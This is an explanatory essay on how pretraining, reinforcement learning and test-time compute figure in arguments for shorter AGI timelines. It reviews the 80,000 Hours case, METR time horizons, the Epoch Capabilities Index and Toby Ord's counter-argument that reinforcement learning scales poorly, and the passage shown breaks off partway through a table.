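# Scaling, reinforcement learning and test-time compute as joint reasons for shorter AGI timelines

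## Three ways to spend compute on a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and increasingly actions on a computer by predicting one word fragment after another. Building and running one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers call compute. They measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Since late 2024, many forecasters have come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner than they did before. By AGI they mean, roughly, an AI system that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A large part of their case is that developers can now spend compute productively in three ways. They can pretrain a bigger model on more data, put the model through reinforcement learning, or let it work longer on each question once people are using it.

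### How each method works

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Suppose the training text includes a recipe with the line "drain the pasta and add the sauce". The network receives everything up to the last "the" and outputs a probability for each possible next token (the word fragment that a language model reads and writes). It might give "sauce" 5% and "bicycle" 2%. The training program looks up the token that actually follows, then shifts all the parameters very slightly in the direction that would have made "sauce" more likely. It does this for trillions of tokens. Grammar, facts and common patterns of argument all help with prediction, so the network learns a good deal of each. The result is called a base model. More compute allows more parameters and more text, and performance improves with compute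 regularly enough that researchers speak of scaling laws.

Reinforcement learning starts from the base model and replaces imitation with trial and error. The variety that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs tasks whose results a program can check. Take three friends splitting a restaurant bill of $84 with a 12.5% tip:

1. The model writes out its working and an answer, usually in several separate attempts.
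2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, $31.50 a head.
3. The training program adjusts the parameters so that the successful attempts become more probable (in one widespread version it scores each attempt against the others in its group).
4. The next problem follows, and so on through a very large stock of them.

The working is called the model's chain of thought, and a model that has learned in this way to write a long one before it answers is called a reasoning model. Earlier chatbots were also trained with reinforcement learning, but the signal came from human raters who judged which replies were more helpful, which is slower and depends on opinion.

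RLVR needs a model that sometimes reaches the right answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a long article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains that the method did not seem to work before 2023 because the models' reasoning steps were too unreliable. If each step is correct 90% of the time, a chain of twenty steps comes out right about 12% of the time, whereas at 99% per step it comes out right about 82% of the time. A better base model can therefore make reinforcement learning possible on problems where it previously didn't work.

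The third method, test-time compute (or inference compute), uses more computation to produce an answer, without changing the model's parameters. A model asked to plan a Saturday with five errands might draft an order, check the opening hours, find that the pharmacy closes at noon, and start again. Each further round produces more tokens, which takes more compute. The operator can also have the model produce sixty-four plans and keep the most common one, or have several copies plan different parts of the day. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) separates forms that a model acquires through training, such as longer chains of thought and larger teams of cooperating agents, from those that the operator adds from outside, such as voting.

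The effect can be large. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, reports results on AIME, a mathematics exam for very strong high-school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a separate scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. The rise from 12% to 74% reflects both reinforcement learning and longer thinking, but the rise from 74% to 93% comes from test-time compute alone, since the trained model is the same.

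### Paying once and paying every time

A developer pays for pretraining and reinforcement learning before release and can spread that cost over every later use. Test-time compute adds a new cost with each question. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training the early reasoning models it studied most likely took less than 20% more compute than training their non-reasoning counterparts. Extended thinking, however, made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

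Suppose, for example, that a model costs $100 million to train, reinforcement learning adds $20 million, and longer thinking raises the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 15. The reinforcement learning adds 2 cents per answer over a billion answers, or a fifth of a cent over ten billion. The thinking adds 14 cents per answer in either case.

Distillation makes the distinction between training compute and per-question compute less sharp. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger or slower one so that it gives similar answers with less compute. A developer can run a model with a lot of compute on many problems, keep the good answers and train the next model on them. The compute used to produce those answers then counts partly as training compute.

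### Charts with a logarithmic axis

Evidence about compute usually comes as a chart with compute along the bottom on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis each further centimetre adds the same amount. On a logarithmic one each further centimetre multiplies by the same factor, commonly ten, which is one order of magnitude. So a straight rising line means that every equal gain costs ten times as much as the last. Take a made-up model whose test score climbs ten points with each tenfold increase:

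| Compute (units) | Score | Extra compute for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – |
| 10 | 50% | 9 |
| 100 | 60% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 900 |

Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, the four scores lie on a straight line. This looks like steady progress, but the next ten points take another 9,000 units of compute. OpenAI's charts for o1, one for reinforcement learning and one for thinking time, also use a logarithmic compute axis. Whether such a line is good news depends on how fast the supply of compute grows and how much ten points are worth, and the chart shows neither.

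Some famous charts instead use a logarithmic vertical axis, with calendar dates along the bottom. A straight line on these charts shows exponential growth, with the quantity doubling at regular intervals. This is nearly the opposite of what a straight line means when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, where each equal gain requires multiplying the input by the same factor.

### Effective compute, time horizons and the ECI

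Forecasters use three measures to turn all this into a trend. The first, effective compute, measures what goes into a model. It is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. 80,000 Hours says that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Using what it called naive extrapolation, an earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that improvements in pretraining methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth around 22,000 times more compute, which is also about threefold a year.

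Effective compute is useful because it puts spending and ideas on one scale, but its second factor, algorithmic efficiency, is very hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected estimates of the yearly efficiency gain in pretraining that range from 1.1 to 300 times. Its own best guess, for all of training, was around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The gain may also depend on scale. In one experiment Epoch discusses, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so there may be no single efficiency factor to multiply by. Even a well-measured increase in effective compute is not enough on its own to predict which new tasks a model will manage.

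The time horizon is a measure of what comes out. It is the work of METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley, California, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes an average of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, of the form

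chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^–(a – b × log t)),

where t is the human time, a reflects how capable the agent is, and b how quickly its success falls away as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon, always shorter, is the length at which it passes through 80%. The gap is wide in practice. As of September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the best models were beyond 16 hours at 50% but at only about three hours at 80%.

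A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human about two hours, not to how long the agent runs, which is typically several times faster than a human on the tasks it completes. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison resembles a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks the background knowledge of someone already working on the project. The tasks also have complete instructions and success criteria that a program can apply. Horizons can be very different in other fields, and METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

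Estimates are also unreliable at the top of the scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR regards values above 16 hours on that collection as unreliable. It published a new round of evaluations in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new evaluations add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

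Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and a constant doubling time can hide changes in the underlying pace of progress.

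The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground. It condenses a model's results on many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI systems) into one score; Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 of them in mid-2026. No model has taken every test, so Epoch borrows a technique from educational testing that allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model gets a capability, each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and a statistical procedure finds the values that best fit all the results together under the rule

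expected score = 1 / (1 + e^–(slope × (capability – difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models of different capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

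Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. The index can track progress long after any single test has become too easy. When it launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. But Epoch AI acknowledges that the index shares the flaws of the benchmarks it combines, in particular that developers can tune models to do well on popular ones. A single score also hides differences between a model's abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI, 166, but did not lead on software engineering, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* noted. And because the ECI and the time horizon both rely mostly on tasks that are easy to score, their agreement about a trend is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent measurements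 would be.

### What a timeline is a timeline of

AGI doesn't correspond to a set point on any of these scales. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or some other milestone will arrive, usually given as a probability for each date, and forecasters choose different milestones. 80,000 Hours defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, a slightly higher bar than matching skilled people. The same article also projects when models will complete month-long software tasks at 80% reliability, when a "digital worker" will be able to do most jobs that people do at a computer, and when AI revenue will reach $10 trillion a year. These milestones could arrive years apart, so two forecasters may name the same year but expect very different events, or name different years without disagreeing.

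### From one method to three

Until 2024 pretraining dominated. A large increase in compute, most of it for pretraining, was the biggest driver of progress between GPT-2 in 2019, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4 in 2023. During 2024 many observers suspected that adding pretraining compute was bringing smaller gains. On 12 September, OpenAI announced o1 and published the two charts showing that accuracy rose with reinforcement learning and with thinking time. Neither idea was new, but outsiders could now see both working in a leading model. OpenAI reported results for a stronger successor, o3, three months later, and in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with a fairly simple version of the training.

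By late 2026 developers were using all three methods together. Reinforcement learning had grown from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to the majority of it, according to 80,000 Hours. Pretraining was growing more slowly than before but still improving models. A much larger pretraining run is the leading explanation for why Anthropic's Mythos model performed well above the trend. Operators were also spending more compute at test time, setting thousands of agents to work on a single task.

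## The case that the three trends together bring AGI closer

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, first published the charity's article on AGI by 2030 in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026. He calls himself a non-expert, and most of the article assembles other people's findings into one argument. In numbered form, and at its strongest, it goes like this:

1. Language models have improved steadily as developers spent more compute on training them. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold.
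2. Since 2024 developers have had other productive uses for compute: reinforcement learning on checkable problems, longer thinking, and agents that carry out long tasks.
3. All of these methods still work, and developers can keep expanding them until at least 2028.
4. When one method weakens, researchers notice and look for another. So far they have found one every year or two.
5. Capabilities should therefore keep improving at roughly the recent rate. That would produce systems that surpass people at coding and scientific reasoning and complete projects of several months on their own.
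6. Such systems would either be close to AGI or speed up AI research enough to bring it about soon afterwards.
7. Compute and the research workforce cannot keep growing this fast much beyond 2030. AGI is therefore more likely to arrive in the next few years than in an equally long period after that.

Todd counts agent scaffolding as a fourth driver of progress, alongside the three ways of spending compute. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it memory and access to tools. The model receives a goal and makes a plan. It then uses a tool such as a web browser, stores the result in memory and revises the plan, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or gives up. Since this takes far more tokens than answering a question, scaffolding partly overlaps with test-time compute.

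A good deal of evidence supports the first two premises. One example is progress on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer but outsiders cannot, even after half an hour on Google. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing in 2023. In autumn 2024, o1 reached 70%, about the level of the PhDs, and o3 passed them three months later.

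Premise 6 is much less secure. Todd suggests that the best objection may be that AI could become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at ill-defined ones that depend on a lot of context. If coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long, so the engineer becomes only 1.8 times as productive. Todd answers that AI is also improving at messier work, and that AI research itself relies heavily on coding and mathematics. He cites forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who estimate that AI tools have made coders at AI companies about twice as productive, and that this would rise to twenty times in 2028 if the trend continued. He thinks three to five years of AI progress could then happen in less than one.

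### Aschenbrenner's earlier version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays published three months before o1 came out. 80,000 Hours still recommends its first chapter as perhaps the most compelling argument for near-term progress. Aschenbrenner estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, close to Todd's twelvefold. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which meant removing limitations that prevent a model from using abilities it already has, for instance by giving it tools or letting it think for longer. He concluded that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

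Since then the balance of his ingredients has shifted from pretraining towards reinforcement learning and longer thinking. OpenAI said its models wrote more than 100 billion tokens in reaching their claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd equates this to more than a thousand years of human thinking. At his assumed rate of 300 tokens a minute, it comes to about 630 years without a break, or well over 2,000 years of ordinary working hours. On the 2027 milestone, OpenAI says its strongest internal model can do the work of a human research intern, which is still short of a researcher but much closer than anything available in 2024.

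### Do the gains multiply?

People who say the methods work together can mean that the gains multiply, that one method drives progress when another slows, or that each method helps improve the others. These claims have different consequences for timelines, and each needs its own evidence.

Effective compute is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, so Todd multiplies fourfold growth in compute by threefold growth in efficiency to get twelvefold growth in effective compute. To illustrate how fast this growth is, 80,000 Hours says the chips that trained GPT-4 in three months could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 about 300,000 times.

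It is less obvious that the gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time multiply. All three compete for the same chips. Test scores also tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so multiplying the compute only adds to the score. Suppose ten times more training raises a model's score by ten points and ten times more thinking raises it by five. If doing both raises it by fifteen, the two gains have added up. For them to multiply, better training would have to increase the gain from extra thinking.

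There is some evidence that it does. By Todd's estimate, GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute before its mistakes piled up, whereas o1 could go on for about an hour, in the sense that it could use the roughly 10,000 tokens that a person might produce in that time. So training increased the amount of thinking that was worth paying for. But this does not give forecasters a second growth factor that they can multiply by the twelvefold. (Whether the methods are independent enough to count as separate reasons for short timelines is a further question.)

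Todd also suggests that paying 100,000 times more for an answer could buy a capability that would otherwise be two years away, so an answer that costs $1 in 2028 would cost $100,000 in 2026. He bases this on work that Epoch AI published in 2023, which he summarises as saying that 100,000 times more thinking can match 1,000 times more training compute. The passage he quotes gives two orders of magnitude, or 100 times, instead of 1,000. That fits his two-year claim better, since two years of twelvefold annual growth come to 144 times.

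### The figures for 2028

80,000 Hours projects that by around 2028 a developer could train a model with 300,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-4. A footnote to the projection gives about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, and a later passage gives "over 100x". The three figures differ mostly because they measure different things.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about five years before 2028. Fourfold annual growth over five years multiplies physical compute by 4^5 = 1,024, the figure in the footnote. Threefold annual growth in efficiency multiplies that by 3^5 = 243, giving 248,832, roughly the 300,000 in the main text. Todd estimates that such a training run would take about 2 × 10^28 FLOP and cost around $6 billion, on a cluster of chips worth about $60 billion.

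The "over 100x" also refers to physical compute, but Todd gets it from a slower growth rate. He says there that the compute available for training will at least triple each year, which multiplies it by at least 243 over five years. He explains in another footnote why he uses two rates. Spending on AI chips has roughly doubled each year and the chips have become about 1.6 times as efficient, so the total supply of AI compute has grown about 3.2 times a year. Training runs grew faster because developers gave them a growing share of that supply. That share can't exceed 100%, so the growth of training runs must eventually slow to the growth rate of the supply.

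Slower growth in effective compute delays the date less than one might expect. If compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold. After five years it would be 59,000 times GPT-4's level, less than a quarter of the higher projection. But it would reach 300,000 times GPT-4's level only about eight months later than it would at twelvefold growth.

The efficiency factor matters far more because nobody knows it well. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training was about tenfold a year, with a plausible range that went down to twofold. The table shows how this uncertainty affects a five-year projection.

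| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Physical compute after five years | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 1,024× | about 249,000× |
| 3× | 3× | 243× | about 59,000× |
| 4× | 2× | 1,024× | about 33,000× |
| 4× | 10× | 1,024× | about 102 million× |

Some efficiency gains may also apply only to certain skills or to small models, and these would not compound over five years. Todd offers a rough check on the threefold figure. He puts the cost of GPT-4's final training run at about $40 million. A threefold gain each year is about tenfold over two years, which would cut that cost to about $4 million. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it spent $6 million on the final training run of its model V3, released about two years after GPT-4. That is more than $4 million, and better algorithms account for only part of the saving, but V3 was also a better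 model than GPT-4. It is therefore roughly on trend, as Todd says, although a single model is weak evidence.

Todd compares the 300,000-fold increase to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so that step took about four years. At the current rate of twelvefold a year, effective compute would have grown only about 21,000-fold in that time. A 300,000-fold increase required growth of more than twentyfold a year. Even if current trends hold, the next step of the same size will therefore take about a year longer. It will probably also be a different kind of step. Todd expects developers to put compute wherever it brings the largest gains, and thinks most of it may go to reinforcement learning. The 2028 model's base model may therefore not be as far beyond GPT-4's as GPT-4's was beyond GPT-2.

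### One method taking over from another

Todd mostly argues that one method takes over as another yields less, which should keep progress at about the old rate. If the gains multiplied instead, progress should have become much faster once reinforcement learning joined pretraining. When pretraining seemed to be running out in 2024, reasoning models arrived and kept the trend lines, in his words, "weirdly steady". He doesn't think this was luck, because researchers can see when a method is yielding less and start to look for another. He expects frequent smaller discoveries, and one as important as the transformer about once a decade. By 2030 he expects at least one new driver of progress, perhaps a way for models to learn from small amounts of data or to go on learning after their release.

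The events of 2025 help tell the two claims apart. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had seen reasonable arguments for a very fast year. If developers greatly increased reinforcement learning and also got large training runs to work, the 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. Developers did both, and GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, against about 210 days historically, which makes progress roughly 50% faster. Progress sped up without a very large jump, which fits one trend taking over from another with some extra speed better than it fits gains that multiply.

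The claim that new drivers of progress take over from old ones rests on only a handful of transitions, and it is easy to name a driver for a good year in hindsight. The latest driver, reinforcement learning, also already takes most of training compute, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total, as 80,000 Hours notes.

Suppose that reinforcement learning's share of training compute was 1% in 2024 and is 60% two years later, while total training compute grows fourfold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning has then grown by a factor of 16 × 60 = 960. Over the next two years, even if its share rises to 100%, it can grow by a factor of at most 16 × 1.67, or about 27. If nothing else changes, a trend that depended on 960-fold growth will be hard to sustain with 27-fold growth. Any forecast that goes beyond the next couple of years therefore depends heavily on premise 4.

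### Checked answers as training data

The claim that each method feeds the others is the most interesting of the three, because it could make progress accelerate. Todd describes two loops. The first turns checked solutions into training data:

1. A developer gives the current model a large number of problems, say 100,000 in mathematics, and has it attempt each one many times.
2. A program checks the final answers, and the developer discards the failures.
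3. The successful attempts, including all the reasoning, become training data for the next model.
4. The next model solves some problems that its predecessor never solved, which gives the developer new solutions to collect.
5. The developer moves on to harder problems and repeats the process.

Test-time compute makes the second step productive. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, 64 attempts will include at least one success 99.9% of the time. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is about 6%. Like reinforcement learning, the loop cannot start on problems that the model never solves.

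The checking program adds information that the model did not have, namely which of its attempts were right. This distinguishes the resulting data from the unfiltered machine-written text that researchers worry makes models deteriorate. Todd argues that the data is better than most of the internet, since it contains the full reasoning and the answers are known to be correct. That may be a little generous, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which a program that checks only the answer does not detect. Even so, the loop gives developers a large supply of new material when they might otherwise run short of text for pretraining.

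Generating training data with a model also takes less compute over time. A developer can distil the model into a smaller one that solves nearly as many problems, then use the smaller one to produce the next batch. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold every two years, the same chips will produce ten times as much data two years from now.

The loop needs a way to check answers. For business strategy or writing, 80,000 Hours proposes that an AI system could grade them, since recognising a good strategy is easier than coming up with one, though this would take longer and need more compute. An AI grader can also make consistent errors, which would train the next model to produce answers that score well even when they are wrong, so the argument is weaker here than for mathematics.

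### Longer thinking followed by distillation

The other loop needs no stock of solved problems, at least in principle. AI researchers know it as iterated distillation and amplification. Take a made-up model that scores 40% on a test when it answers quickly:

1. The developer lets the model think 100 times longer, and its score rises to 60%. This is the amplification.
2. The developer trains a new model to give those better answers straight away. It scores 55% when it answers quickly. This is the distillation.
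3. The developer lets the new model think 100 times longer as well, and it reaches perhaps 70%.
4. The developer distils those answers into a third model, and so on.

The most important factor is how much the third step adds. The first round raised the quick score by 15 points. If every later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 15, 7.5, 3.75 and so on, which sum to 30, and the quick score never gets past 70%. If the gains shrink more slowly, the score can rise much further. So to tell whether progress will accelerate, continue or fade out, we would need to know how much each round adds, not just that a feedback loop exists.

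The main precedent is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that learned to play Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero has a neural network that estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore many possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. After the game, the training program adjusts the network to bring its first guess closer to the move the search chose, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides a better search in the next game. According to 80,000 Hours, this made AlphaZero superhuman at Go within a couple of days, without any human games to learn from.

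AlphaZero shows that a model can improve a great deal by repeatedly training on the results of its own search. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules specify exactly which moves are legal and who has won, and a computer can apply them millions of times with little computation. Mathematics with checkable answers and programming with good automatic tests come fairly close to this, but a plan for reorganising a hospital can't be checked this way. On tasks like that, longer thinking may just produce a more elaborate mistake, which distillation will then train the next model to repeat. Language models do have one advantage over AlphaZero, because they start with everything they learned in pretraining, while AlphaZero started with random play.

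### A test of the argument: FrontierMath

In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted the best AI scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. He expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so models passed his first figure at least a year early and came within three points of the second more than three years early.

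Todd gives these numbers simply as scores on FrontierMath, which has a main set of problems, Tiers 1 to 3, and a harder Tier 4. His forecast and both results most likely concern Tiers 1 to 3. The 40% matches what OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 on those tiers in December 2025. The revised 80,000 Hours article says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4 in September 2026, the same month as the 94%, but these seem to be separate results. OpenAI gives Astra's Tier 4 score as 98%, on a corrected set of 43 problems, and no whole number of problems out of 43 comes to 94%.

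In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Wrong reference answers lower the scores of models that solve those problems correctly, so part of the rise to 94% may come from the corrections. But models had already reached 40% on the old problems, above Todd's 32%.

Extrapolating the trend proved more accurate than Todd's judgement. The March 2025 version of his article roughly extrapolated FrontierMath scores to between 50% and saturation by the end of 2026. Five months later he forecast 32%. Todd now says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also says he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much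 closer to a high one than it appears.

Some of his other forecasts were also too slow. He predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year earlier. He considers this forecast and the FrontierMath one much too slow. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. OpenAI claimed to have done so in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By his count, three other forecasts are within the ranges he gave. He thinks his prediction of an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026 is on track. His forecast that AI would assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027 could still come true, and his forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

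These results support premises 3 and 5 in mathematics and programming, but they are much weaker evidence about premise 6. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who expect rapid progress on benchmarks may still expect AGI to arrive late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil could therefore have predicted the FrontierMath result exactly without changing his timeline.

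### Todd's probabilities, and what he changed

Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, gives three scenarios that assume no major pause. He puts about 40% on a fast scenario, in which AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, possibly as early as 2027. He puts 30% on a medium one, in which progress starts to slow after 2029 but such AI still arrives before 2036. The last 30% covers everything else, including a long scenario in which AI becomes excellent at clearly defined tasks but never manages the ill-defined ones that would change the economy. He says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. He defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. He thinks the chance of AGI by 2035 is above 50%, and that anyone who puts the chance before 2030 below 10% is clearly overconfident.

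The medium and long scenarios depend on premise 7. Todd expects the supply of chips and power to limit the growth of compute after about 2028, and the pool of potential researchers to run low in the early 2030s. If growth in both compute and the research workforce slows sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. These limits matter less if AI can take over much of the research before then.

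In March 2025 Todd had only two scenarios, transformative AI by around 2030 or a marked slowdown, and gave them roughly equal odds. The new 40% may not be a reduction, since the fast scenario now ends sooner and part of the old 50% would fall under the medium one. But it isn't clearly an increase either, which is surprising given that he has just concluded he underestimated the pace of progress. He doesn't explain this directly, but one possible reason is that the years of unusually fast growth in reinforcement learning are over and the date at which he expects compute growth to slow has come closer.

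Todd used to write that agents "already work a bit", and now says that in 2026 they started to work a lot. He had described answering unsolved scientific questions as a possible next leap, and now reports OpenAI's claim that a model solved more than 100 open problems in mathematics. He also stopped citing a study in which an AI tool supposedly made materials scientists 80% more productive, after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said it had no confidence in the data.

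Opinion in the field shifted much more than Todd's numbers did. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines spread after o1 and o3, scepticism followed during 2025, and many experts in early 2026 suddenly predicted an imminent intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the charity's podcast, reviewed the new evidence point by point and found it less decisive than it first looks, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

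Even so, the disagreement has narrowed. Todd calls Erdil's case against near-term AGI probably the most influential. In November 2026, Erdil discussed his views with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with very short timelines. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

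## The case that returns will run down

Todd's argument needs developers to keep finding productive uses for more compute until at least 2028. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, expects one of those uses, reinforcement learning, to become too expensive to expand well before then. He accepts that it brought impressive gains in 2024 and 2025. But he thinks the return on each unit of compute was poor all along, and that developers could afford it only because they started from almost nothing. He made the case in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay of October 2025, and more fully a month later in the paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

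### Two slopes in OpenAI's charts

Ord starts from the two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. They plot accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam against compute on a logarithmic axis, one for test-time compute and the other for reinforcement learning. Each chart covers an almost exactly 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% with test-time compute and from about 33% to 66% with reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase therefore adds about 30 percentage points for test-time compute and 16.5 for reinforcement learning.

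Ord treats the slope for reinforcement learning as half the slope for thinking. Reinforcement learning therefore needs twice as many orders of magnitude to deliver the same gain, which means squaring the factor by which it is scaled up. Matching about 3 times more thinking takes 10 times more reinforcement learning, and matching 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more.

The 10,000 is a round number. Dividing 60 points by 16.5 gives 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times. But a straight line can't be exactly right, because scores have to flatten out near 0% and 100%, and Ord takes the straight stretch to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. Fitting a curve of the kind METR uses to the same readings gives about 11,000 times. Both results are close to four orders of magnitude.

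A second chart, from the launch of o3, gives a similar slope. On another version of AIME, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of training, three for o1 and one more for o3, which is 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord also compares the finished models. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, so his rule implies that it should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and it does in OpenAI's chart of scores against tokens. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. This is weaker evidence because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning, but it fits his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much as o3.

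According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, better pretraining can't explain the differences between them, which removes one confounder from Ord's comparison. Better training problems or algorithms could still explain some of the differences, in which case compute explains less than he thinks.

The slope for thinking time has more support than the one for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows almost the same climb from 20% to 80% on an AIME test, and so do several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On some benchmarks, though, the score levels off below 80%. Ord knows of no training curves for reinforcement learning from OpenAI except on AIME, and other developers mostly keep theirs confidential.

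### From 10,000 to a million

Ord then asks how much reinforcement learning it would take to match a GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He calls his answer an educated guess. The table shows the derivation, starting from the charts.

| Step | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the slopes in the o1 charts | A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking | A few points on one exam give the true slopes |
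| Match 100 times more thinking | 10,000 times more reinforcement learning | The line stays roughly straight beyond the range of the first chart |
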